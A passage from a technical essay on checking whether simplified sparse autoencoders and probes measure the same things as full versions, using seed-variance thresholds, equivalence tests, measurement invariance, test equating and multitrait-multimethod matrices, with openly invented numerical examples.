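Chanin ran each metric five times on one SAE with different evaluation seeds and calculated how large a gap between two single runs has to be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation:

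minimum reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × s

Here s is the standard deviation across the five runs. The multiplier is √2 × 2.78. The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual factor for a 95 per cent test when s is estimated from five runs. For sae-probes with five latents, s was 0.002 and the minimum reliable difference was 0.008. For autointerp, s was 0.004 and the minimum was 0.016.

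Suppose a full SAE scores 0.800 on sae-probes and 0.839 on autointerp, and its simplified version scores 0.01 lower on each. That gap is larger than the threshold for sae-probes, so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the difference there. The autointerp result is inconclusive because the gap is below that benchmark's threshold.

The thresholds also depend on the SAE. For a Llama-3.1-8B SAE, s on the same sae-probes metric was 0.003, which gives a threshold of about 0.012, so the 0.01 gap would no longer count as reliable. Averaging several evaluation runs lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives an autointerp threshold of about 2.27 × 0.004, or 0.009. The paper gives a multiplier of 1.6 for this case, which doesn't match its own formula and would make the threshold too lenient.

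Both thresholds come from repeated tests of a single trained SAE, so more evaluation runs can't show whether the gap would remain after retraining. In the Matryoshka comparison, training seeds accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in scores on SAEBench's older sparse-probing metric with one latent, and the choice of variant for only 5 per cent. Someone who trains each version once could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for the effect of a constraint.

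Autointerp has further sources of noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For all four kinds of autointerp score they tested, these factors together explained more of the variance than the SAE's design did. The ten best-scoring latents from one random draw often overlapped with those from another no more than expected by chance. Both versions of a tool should therefore go through the same pipeline, and a change in one latent's score is poor evidence that the latent itself has changed.

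### How much a new seed changes

Retraining an SAE with a new seed can replace most of its latents, even without any simplification. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched their latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. About 30 per cent of latents were shared between SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent between a smaller pair on Pythia-160M.

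If a full and a simplified SAE share 30 per cent of their latents, the constraint may have changed no more than a new seed would. A fair comparison needs the average overlap between full SAEs, between simplified SAEs, and across the two versions. Five seeds per version give 10, 10 and 25 pairs respectively. If all three averages are about 30 per cent, there is no sign that the constraint changes which latents training finds. If the average is 30 per cent within each version but only 10 per cent across them, the constraint almost certainly changes which latents training finds.

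The baseline rate at which latents reappear across runs depends on the dictionary and on the definition of a match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time. Their SAEs had only 16,384 latents, and they matched latents by their decoder vectors alone. Latents that almost never reappeared made up 5 to 12 per cent of the total with TopK and less than 1 per cent with an L1 penalty instead, but reconstruction was generally worse with L1.

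Some simplifications may change how well SAEs trained from different seeds agree. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. When they initialized the decoder as the transpose of the encoder and held its vectors at length 1, the share of latents with a close decoder match in another seed rose from 3.6 to 48 per cent. They made both changes together, and the encoder and decoder weights could become different during training, so this isn't a test of tied weights.

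They also added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of active latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent, while average autointerp scores hardly changed. But at one sparsity level, the number of usable latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would give much of the same benefit. Their result also shows that two SAEs can have similar average autointerp scores even when one has far fewer usable latents.

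Two SAEs can also have different latents but capture the same structure. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Runs with different seeds had learned different axes within much the same subspace. If a simplified SAE has lost some latents, researchers should check whether the remaining latents still span the directions of the lost ones.

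When the true features are unknown, agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds can sometimes indicate how well they have been recovered. In a small test with planted features, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found that agreement between five seeds closely followed recovery of the true directions. However, the number of active latents matched the true number of active features, which nobody can arrange on a real model. Agreement can also be high when the latents are wrong. If absorption lowers the training loss, SAEs trained from every seed may learn the same absorbed latents.

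### Showing that two versions are equivalent

A small or noisy experiment will usually find no significant difference between the two versions even when a large one exists. Such a result therefore doesn't show that the simplification is harmless, though people often conclude that it is. To show equivalence, a researcher has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Drug regulators use this approach for generic medicines.

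Here is an invented example. A latent flags harmful requests for human review, and about 1,000 such requests arrive each day. The team can accept 20 extra misses a day, so the margin for recall is 0.02. The researcher trains both versions with five seeds and subtracts the simplified version's recall from the full version's:

0.031, −0.012, 0.024, 0.003, 0.014

The average loss is 0.012, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.033. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes 0.03, which would mean 30 extra misses a day.

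The standard equivalence test at the 5 per cent level requires the 90 per cent interval to lie entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. Here it runs from −0.004 to 0.028, so the researcher can't claim equivalence either. If 20 seeds gave the same average and spread, the 90 per cent interval would run from 0.005 to 0.019, which is inside the margin. The 95 per cent interval would exclude zero, so the difference between the two versions would be statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent for this purpose.

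The researcher should choose the equivalence margin based on the tool's intended use, before seeing the results. The margin shouldn't be based on the benchmark's minimum reliable difference, because a noisier benchmark would then make equivalence easier to claim. If the acceptable loss is smaller than the noise, the researcher needs more runs or a better metric.

When the use doesn't suggest a number, the degraded controls can help set one. In Chanin's tests, the trained SAE scored 0.881 on sae-probes and a random SAE with matched sparsity scored 0.745. A loss of 0.01 is therefore about 7 per cent of the trained SAE's gain over random weights, though it is only 1 per cent of the full scale from 0 to 1.

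Each important group of planted features needs its own test. A simplified SAE could be equivalent to the original on average while failing on every nested feature, if nested features are a small part of the data. Requiring every group to pass doesn't increase the risk of a false claim of equivalence, because each extra group makes passing harder.

### Structures that nobody planted

Planted data can reveal only the problems that someone thought to include. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns", and that nobody knows the right number of features or amount of overlap to use. Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single direction, so a simplified SAE could do well on the benchmark and still handle the circular representation of weekdays in Llama differently from the full version.

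They describe the benchmark as a lower bound because a design that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. That is reasonable for general-purpose SAEs but less clear for a particular simplification. A tied SAE that fails when directions overlap by 0.6 may work well on a network where the relevant features barely overlap. Researchers can therefore use a failure on planted data to decide which property of the real network to measure next.

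Real latents can also fail in ways that are hard to reproduce with planted data. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) asked a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent fired on them. In one large SAE for Gemma-2-2B, 82 of 1,347 latents with high autointerp scores fired on at most half of the new texts. Absorption could explain some of these failures, but the method doesn't identify their causes, so a researcher wouldn't know what to plant to reproduce the rest.

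## Testing whether the two versions measure alike across concepts, layers and models

A simplified tool can agree with the full one on average and still change how different kinds of concept compare. Suppose a researcher uses a simplified SAE to test whether a network represents nested concepts more weakly than independent ones, or whether it represents French more strongly at layer 12 than at layer 6. The researcher must assume that a given score means the same thing for both kinds of concept, or at both layers. Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance and have developed ways to test it in questionnaires. Nobody seems to have published such a test comparing a full interpretability tool with a simplified one, so most of what follows about applying it to these tools is derived or argued by analogy.

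### Equal amounts and equal scores

A test is measurement invariant if people with the same amount of an attribute have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a definition that amounts to

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

Here, x is a person's score or list of scores (not an activation), η is the amount of the attribute, g is the group, and F is the distribution of the scores.

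Groups can still have different average scores. If nurses really are more anxious than pilots, an invariant anxiety test will give nurses higher scores. The definition excludes only score differences between nurses and pilots who are equally anxious.

Meredith warns that invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance once a researcher also divides them by age. Likewise, a tool could be invariant between layers 6 and 12 overall but treat nested and independent concepts differently within each layer.

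### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe η directly, so psychologists usually test for invariance with a model of how the attribute produces the scores:

x = τ + Λη + ε

Here x lists a person's answers to several questions about the same attribute. The loadings, Λ, are how much each answer rises per unit of η. The intercepts, τ, are the expected answers when η is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answers. If a question has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.5, a person with η = 4 should score about 3.

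Researchers fit this model to all the groups together and add one constraint at a time.

| Level | What the groups must share | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions depend on which attribute | Saying that the same structure appears in each group |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing relationships, such as how anxiety varies with sleep |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing the groups' averages |
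| Strict | The variance of ε as well | Applying one cut-off to individuals from different groups |

Meredith argued that selecting individuals fairly requires the strict level, though many researchers stop at the scalar level. Suppose equally able applicants from two groups score 0.8 on average, and the cut-off is 1. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one group and 0.4 in the other, about 2 per cent of the first group and 31 per cent of the second pass. A latent with a fixed threshold has the same problem if its values are noisier at one layer than at another.

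Even strict invariance may not be enough for interpreting a single score, as Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows. Scalar invariance means that equal amounts of the attribute give equal expected scores. Someone reading a score needs the reverse, that equal scores indicate equal expected amounts. In Sočan's model,

expected η = κ(1 − ω) + ωC

where κ is the group's average, C is the person's score converted to the scale of η, and ω is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the attribute. Say a latent for French gives C = 2 on one token in an English newspaper and one in a French newspaper, with ω = 0.8 for both. If the average strength of French is 0.1 in the first paper and 2 in the second, the expected strengths are 1.62 and 2. The difference shrinks as ω approaches 1, so it matters most for noisy tools.

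### How much misfit to allow

Each added constraint makes the model fit a little worse, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Researchers therefore often look at the change in the comparative fit index (CFI), which compares the model with one in which the questions are unrelated. The best possible CFI is 1.

*Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* takes a common rule from a paper by Chen. The rule allows the CFI to fall by at most 0.01 at each step and sets limits on two other indices. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* allows a fall of 0.02, while *Factor Structure and Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Demand Control Support Model* mentions a proposed cut-off of 0.002. A fall from 0.960 to 0.955 is within the first two CFI limits but exceeds the third.

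Putnick and Bornstein's *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (2016) found that psychologists who reported indices of this kind also tended to report higher levels of invariance, so the indices may be more lenient than the significance test. About a third of the tests in the review ended in partial invariance, where researchers let a few loadings or intercepts differ between groups. The cut-offs were designed for questionnaires, and nothing suggests that they would suit sparse autoencoders.

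### Differential item functioning

Sometimes only one question causes the problem. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from different groups with the same amount of the attribute tend to answer it differently. For example, an arithmetic question about cricket scores may be harder for people who don't know cricket, even if they are as good at arithmetic as people who do.

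Researchers test for DIF by comparing people of similar ability or by using item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) applied item response theory and the factor model to mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

With an SAE, a latent takes the place of a question. Suppose a latent fires on 70 per cent of French tokens in web pages but only 40 per cent in chat logs. The gap could arise because the French in the chat logs is weaker. If the gap remains among tokens on which French is equally strong, the latent works differently on chat.

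Meredith thought that this kind of bias probably comes from attributes the test was not meant to measure. For example, in the earlier Spanish and Portuguese case, the latent for Spanish with tied weights rose by 0.6 for every unit of Portuguese. If one collection of texts has no Portuguese and another has an average Portuguese strength of 0.5, the latent's values for the same amount of Spanish will be 0.3 higher on average in the second collection. An untied encoder can remove this difference.

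### From people to concepts

The groups being compared are layers, models or kinds of concept. Each version of the tool is like a questionnaire, with concepts in place of the people who answer it, so the sample size is the number of concepts. Running 10,000 tokens for each of six concepts gives precise scores, but a comparison between kinds of concept still has a sample size of six.

In psychology, *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems* compares two questionnaires about children's difficulties by treating each questionnaire as a group in a factor model. The full and simplified versions of a tool could be compared in the same way, provided that each version gives several scores per concept and those scores correspond across versions.

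The intercept τ in the factor model is the expected score when the concept is absent, whatever produces that score. It is easy to confuse with the bias term b, which is a number inside the tool. In the earlier probe example, activations had the form (2, s, t), and a bias-free probe with w = (−1.5, 1, 0) gave the score s − 3. If s is the strength of the concept, then τ is −3 even though the probe has no bias term. A full probe with w = (0, 1, 0) and b = −3 has the same τ.

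Removing the bias term can make τ differ between groups. Suppose the constant entry is 2 for prose and 4 for code. The full probe gives s − 3 for both, but the bias-free probe gives s − 3 for prose and s − 6 for code. Comparing average scores would then make the concept look much weaker in code.

Models are also hard to compare with each other because a unit of French in one model's activations has no obvious equivalent in another's. A researcher can define the amount of French from the text, for example as the share of French words in a passage, and run the same passages through both models. Alternatively, the researcher can compare the simplified score with the full score within each model and check whether the relationship is the same in both. This avoids comparing the models' activations directly, but the researcher still has to express any offset between the scores in a common unit,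 such as the standard deviation of each model's full scores.

It may also be unclear what the factor η represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) fitted factor models to the benchmark scores of many language models and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. With concepts, η could instead reflect how common each concept is, because common concepts give every version of a tool more training examples. A researcher should check how closely η follows concept frequency before interpreting it as strength.

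### An offset for nested concepts only

If every simplified score is 0.8 times the full score, the difference is harmless, because dividing by 0.8 recovers the full score. Comparisons between groups fail when the relationship between the two scores depends on the group.

In the invented example below, a concept's score is the average value of its latent on tokens where the concept is present. The simplified score is 0.8 times the full score for independent concepts. For nested concepts, it is 0.8 times the full score, minus 0.3.

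| Concept | Kind | Full score | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| B | Independent | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| C | Independent | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| D | Nested | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| E | Nested | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| F | Nested | 2.1 | 1.38 |

Both versions rank the independent concepts in the order A, B, C, from weakest to strongest, and the nested concepts in the order D, E, F. But the full version scores D above A, E above B and F above C, while the simplified version reverses all three comparisons. On average, nested concepts score 0.1 higher than independent ones with the full version and 0.22 lower with the simplified version. Someone using only the simplified version would conclude that the network represents nested concepts more weakly than independent ones.

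The overall correlation between the two versions is 0.90, which many people would take as a sign that the simplification is safe. A regression with terms for the group reveals the problem:

simplified = a + b × full + c × N + d × N × full

N is 1 for nested concepts and 0 for independent ones, and a = 0, b = 0.8, c = −0.3 and d = 0. The nonzero c is a difference in intercepts, so if the full version is invariant, the simplified one fails at the scalar level. A nonzero d would be a difference in slopes, and the simplified version would then fail at the metric level. To check the strict level, the researcher compares how widely the points scatter around the line in each group. Wu, Li and Zumbo also use regression to explain strict invariance in their guide to comparing questionnaires between countries.

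Without the group terms, the fitted line lies 0.13 to 0.17 below every independent concept and the same distance above every nested one, so plotting these errors by group is a quick first check.

A nonzero c shows that the versions disagree about the groups, but not which version is wrong. If the simplification is tying, the full version may be the wrong one, because absorption can lower an untied parent latent's scores.

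Noise in the full scores can also produce a false difference between groups. Suppose that both versions measure strength correctly, apart from independent errors. The average strength is 1 for independent concepts and 2 for nested ones, and strength accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in the full scores within each group. By Sočan's formula, the regression gives 0.2 + 0.8 × full for independent concepts and 0.4 + 0.8 × full for nested ones. Noise alone creates the gap of 0.2 between the groups and lowers the slope from 1 to 0.8.

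On planted data, the researcher can avoid this by using the planted strengths in the regression instead of the full scores. On a real network, they can train a second full version from another seed and regress its scores on those of the first. If the nested concepts show a similar gap between the two full versions, the simplification probably didn't cause the original gap.

When the offset is real, subtracting it may not fully correct the simplified scores. A latent's value can't go below zero, so any nested concept with a full score below 0.375 would get a simplified score of zero. No later conversion could recover the differences between those concepts' full scores.

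### Test equating

Invariance tests were designed for one questionnaire given to several groups. A full tool and its simplified version are more like two forms of an exam. Examiners compare such forms through test equating, which converts scores on one form so that they are interchangeable with scores on the other.

The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) treats equating separately from scaling, which sets the scale for reporting scores. Fixing an SAE's decoder vectors at length 1 is a kind of scaling. It gives the latent values a unit, but a value of 3 in one version need not mean the same as a 3 in the other.

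*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) lists five requirements for equating two forms of a test. The forms must measure the same construct and be equally reliable. The conversion between them must be reversible, test-takers must have no reason to prefer one form, and the conversion must be the same in every population. Regression is not reversible, because when the two scores are not perfectly correlated, the equation that predicts full scores from simplified ones is not the inverse of the equation that predicts simplified scores from full ones. Equal reliability could also be hard for a simplified tool to achieve. If the tool is noisier than the full version, a conversion can match the two sets of scores on average but can't make individual scores equally reliable.

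A common method is linear equating, which matches the means and standard deviations of the two forms:

converted score = μ_X + (σ_X / σ_Y)(y − μ_Y)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on each form, and y is the score on form Y to be converted to form X. Examiners check the last of the five requirements by computing the conversion separately for each group. The root mean square difference (RMSD) measures how far the groups' conversions differ from the overall conversion at a given score, as a fraction of the standard deviation on form X.

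von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, applied this to two 40-question forms of a professional licensing exam, each taken by about 5,400 people. A score of 20 on form Y converts to 18.7 on form X using the men's results and 18.8 using the women's. The RMSD was never above 0.05 at any score. They compared it with 0.07, which corresponds to half a point on the exam, roughly the smallest difference that survives rounding.

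In the six-concept example, the formula for independent concepts converts a simplified score of 0.98 to a full score of 1.23, while the formula for nested concepts converts it to 1.60. A single conversion for all six gives 1.42. The RMSD at that score is 0.46, so no single conversion would work for both kinds of concept.

Estimating the RMSD precisely takes a lot of data. In the licensing exam, the upper end of the RMSD's 95 per cent confidence interval was above 0.07 for most scores, even with thousands of people. Averaging over all scores gave a more precise estimate of 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02. When von Davier and colleagues repeated the calculation with samples of 500, the standard error of that average rose to at least 0.10. A study of a few hundred concepts could probably detect a difference as large as the one in the example, but it couldn't rule out a small one.

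Exam designers face nearly the same question when they revise a test. Liu, Feigenbaum and Dorans (2005), in *Invariance of Linkings of the Revised 2005 SAT Reasoning Test*, linked prototypes of the new SAT's reading and mathematics sections to the existing sections and studied whether the links held for both men and women. A researcher who simplifies an interpretability tool could similarly link the simplified version's scores to the original's and check whether the link holds for different kinds of concept.

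### The Rasch dispute

Psychometricians also disagree about whether to constrain a measurement model for the sake of clarity when a looser model fits better. The Rasch model gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly as

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

where θ is the person's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A looser model multiplies θ − d by a number fitted separately for each question, which sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates. The looser model can always fit at least as well, because setting all these numbers to 1 gives back the Rasch model.

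The Rasch model's constraint puts the questions in the same order of difficulty for everyone. Under the looser model, the order can depend on a person's ability. Suppose one question has d = 0 and a multiplier of 0.5, and another has d = 0.5 and a multiplier of 2. A person with ability 0 has a 50 per cent chance of answering the first correctly and a 27 per cent chance on the second, so the second is harder. For a person with ability 2, the chances are 73 and 95 per cent, so the first is harder.

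Supporters of the Rasch model tend to keep the constraint and investigate data that break it. Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, took this position in criticising Dorans and Holland, who had written that the data rarely show when someone has equated two tests inappropriately. Fisher replied that measurement models with invariance built in produce many warning signs, in statistics of poor fit and in plots of measures that change between samples. Fisher also wanted researchers to compare results with and without inconsistent observations.

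Removing whatever doesn't fit can leave an orderly test of something narrower. In *To Check or Not to Check?*, Robitzsch (2023) makes a related objection to partial invariance, because giving a test question its own parameters in each group practically removes it from the comparison, and so the statistical model changes the research question. Robitzsch would remove a test question only if there is reason to think the difference between groups is unrelated to the construct.

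The Rasch argument is the best case for a simplified tool that fits worse than the full one. For example, the places where a tied SAE fits badly may show where its assumption of a single direction per feature fails. But a researcher who wants to understand a network can't drop its awkward features the way an examiner can drop a bad question. Training can also hide the misfit by moving the latents, as in the earlier example of tied latents for Spanish and Portuguese. The argument therefore needs a check on features with known labels.

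### A proposed test for circuit metrics

The closest existing proposal in interpretability concerns circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* describes a test for faithfulness scores, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour. A researcher scores all the circuits on several tasks and sets of prompts, then checks whether their ranking stays the same. A rank correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance, 0.7 to 0.9 as partial invariance, and anything lower as a failure. The project also recommends investigating further if more than 20 per cent of items show differential item functioning.

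The project names a script for running the test but reports no results from it. It also gives no derivation for the cut-offs, so they are best treated as suggestions.

A rank correlation above 0.9 also doesn't guarantee that comparisons between groups are valid, although the project says it does. Suppose five circuits score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on one set of prompts, and each scores 0.2 lower on another set only because the metric has a lower intercept there. The rank correlation is 1, but comparing scores between the two sets would be misleading. The project's separate DIF analysis might detect this problem.

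The result also depends on how widely the scores are spread. The six concepts above have a rank correlation of 0.83 between versions, which would count as partial invariance. If the full scores were instead 1, 3 and 5 for the independent concepts and 2, 4 and 6 for the nested ones, the same 0.3 offset would leave the ranking unchanged, and the correlation would be 1.

A related rule, Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, calls for tests on different models and different prompt templates. A metric passes the template test if its differences between templates are not statistically significant. Passing is therefore easier with less data, so an equivalence test with a chosen margin would be better.

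As a simpler substitute for full invariance testing between models, Mechanistic Validity suggests subtracting the score each model gets before training. In its example, the gain over the untrained model is 0.04 for GPT-2 Small and 0.02 for Pythia, and it treats these gains as directly comparable. In the factor model, the subtraction can remove a difference in τ but not in Λ. If Pythia's score rises only half as much as GPT-2 Small's for the same amount of structure, the two gains represent equal amounts of structure.

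### Matching latents first

The latents of a full and a simplified SAE have no fixed correspondence, unlike exam questions, which are the same for everyone who answers them. The researcher has to match the latents before testing anything beyond the configural level, and the matching method can determine the result. Probes avoid this problem because each one has a label from the start.

Matching latents by the cosine of their decoder vectors favours the latents that the simplification changed least. Suppose a researcher studies 50 independent and 50 nested concepts, and finds close matches for all the independent ones but only 20 of the nested ones. Among the 70 matched pairs, the two versions' scores could be related in the same way for both kinds of concept. The researcher might then report invariance, even though the simplified SAE has no close match for 30 of the nested concepts.

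It would be safer to choose the best latent for each concept separately in each version, using labelled text, and then score it on different text. Reusing the same text would favour a version with more latents, because it has more chances to match the labels by luck. Concepts without a good latent should stay in the results as failures. If several latents share a concept, the researcher can combine them into one score, using the same rule for both versions.

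### What invariance leaves open

A measure can be invariant without being valid. A latent that never fires, for example, gives zero for every concept at every layer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, using language models that judge whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They made harmless edits to the claims, which should leave the verdict unchanged, and other edits that should change it. They set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90 per cent of verdicts survived the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have changed it.

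The same pair of tests would work for a simplified tool. A researcher could reword French passages without changing the language, then translate single sentences into English, and check whether each version's result changes only in the second case. Chen and colleagues advise comparing judges at equal invariance, because moving a threshold can improve one rate while worsening the other. This matters for tools without biases, because their thresholds may differ from the full version's.

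Some psychometricians doubt that routine invariance testing is worthwhile. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) calls it rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. Robitzsch argues that invariance is not sufficient for validity, because an outside influence that affects all the questions equally will go unnoticed, and not necessary, because questions may work differently for men and women for reasons that belong to the construct. Robitzsch would still compare men and women on six self-concept questions that are not invariant, as long as the test stays fixed and the conclusion is only about that test.

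These objections apply more strongly to comparing networks than to comparing versions of a tool. Two networks may really represent French differently, and forcing their scores to behave alike could hide that difference. A full and a simplified tool receive the same activations, so this concern doesn't apply. Robitzsch's defence also depends on keeping the test fixed, and simplifying a tool changes the test.

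## Checking against other methods, interventions and new data

Two versions of one SAE usually share training text, training code and an activation function, and a flaw in any of these can lead both versions to the same wrong result. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the pair.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. An anxiety questionnaire, for example, picks up anxiety but also people's habit of agreeing with statements. They defined reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways. By these definitions, agreement between a full SAE and its simplified version is closer to reliability than to validity.

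A researcher can separate trait from method by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and correlating all the scores. One of Campbell and Fiske's examples is a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. Hunger on the wheel correlated 0.48 with hunger in the box but 0.87 with thirst on the wheel. That 0.87 was about as high as the wheel's retest correlations, 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst, so the wheel's two scores were almost interchangeable and probably measured mostly how much each rat ran.

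Here is an invented matrix for a simplified SAE. A researcher chooses 500 documents so that French and legal language are unrelated, then scores each document for both. Each concept has one latent in the full SAE, one latent in the simplified SAE and a supervised linear probe. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning the correlations between scores from two samples of each document's tokens.

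| | Full: French | Full: legal | Simplified: French | Simplified: legal | Probe: French | Probe: legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: French | (0.72) | | | | | |
| Full: legal | 0.36 | (0.72) | | | | |
| Simplified: French | 0.66 | 0.54 | (0.85) | | | |
| Simplified: legal | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.81 | (0.85) | | |
| Probe: French | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | (0.81) | |
| Probe: legal | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | (0.81) |

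The two SAEs' French latents correlate at 0.66, but that alone does not justify the simplification. The full SAE's French latent also correlates at 0.54 with the simplified SAE's legal latent, so most of the agreement has nothing to do with French. The simplified SAE's French and legal latents correlate at 0.81, nearly as high as their reliabilities, while its French latent correlates at only 0.18 with the probe's French score.

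The numbers come from a simple model. Each full latent has a weight of 0.6 on its concept and 0.6 on a nuisance that affects every latent, such as the length of the activation. Each simplified latent has weights of 0.2 and 0.9. The agreement of 0.66 is then

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.12 + 0.54

and only the 0.12 comes from French. The rest is what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

Campbell and Fiske wanted measurements of the same trait by different methods to correlate well above zero, and more strongly than measurements where both trait and method differ. Ideally, they should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. When compared with the probe, the full SAE meets this last condition (0.54 against 0.36), but the simplified SAE fails it (0.18 against 0.81). Campbell and Fiske's remaining criterion, that traits should relate to each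 other in the same pattern under every method, takes at least three traits to test.

Random error lowers all these correlations. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the matrix from several indicators of each score and tests the criteria statistically. A rougher correction is to divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. This raises the simplified SAE's correlation between French and legal language from 0.81 to 0.95, so its two latents measure nearly the same thing.

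The probe is not a fully independent method, since it uses the same activations as the SAEs. It is even less independent if the researcher chose the latents using the labels that trained the probe. The matrix should include closely related concepts as well as unrelated ones, because a latent that separates French from legal language may still fail to separate French from Spanish.

### Prompt wording as a method

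The effects of the method can outweigh the real signal in an interpretability score. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a language model represents that it is being tested. The usual probe direction is the difference between the model's average activation on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same throughout.

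Two directions computed on different tasks from the same pair of wordings had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. Whether larger models seemed more aware of tests also depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the ordinary-use wording gave three correlations between score and model size: 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. The choice of model accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in scores. These figures depend on the wordings Noël chose, but two published studies with opposite findings about model size both fall within this range of correlations.

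A full probe and a simplified one trained with the same wording could agree almost perfectly because both depend on that wording. More test items would hardly help. Noël estimates that unlimited items would raise the reliability of comparisons between models from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. A better check would be to fit both probes under several wordings and see whether they still agree when the wordings differ.

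### Probes trained on random labels

A tool that can fit any set of labels will also fit the labels for a real property, such as whether a text is in French. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can fit arbitrary labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict the labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

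| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equivalent in accuracy, but each simplified probe is clearly more selective than its fuller version, because it lost at most 0.2 points on the real task and much more on the random one. If both versions of a tool score 93 per cent on random labels, their agreement on real labels is weak evidence that either one depends on structure in the network.

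Other researchers have criticised the design of these control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" always gets the same random label, while its real tag can be noun or verb depending on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. The second objection matters less when comparing a full and a simplified probe, since both receive the same activations.

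A good control also depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes for success and failure could have scored well by inferring an activation's position and predicting the usual success rate there, so the control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. This left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in area under the ROC curve for one model and 0.26 for the other. Similarly, if a bias-free French probe might be using the difference between web pages and chat logs, the researcher can shuffle the French labels within each source.

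### SAEs with random parts

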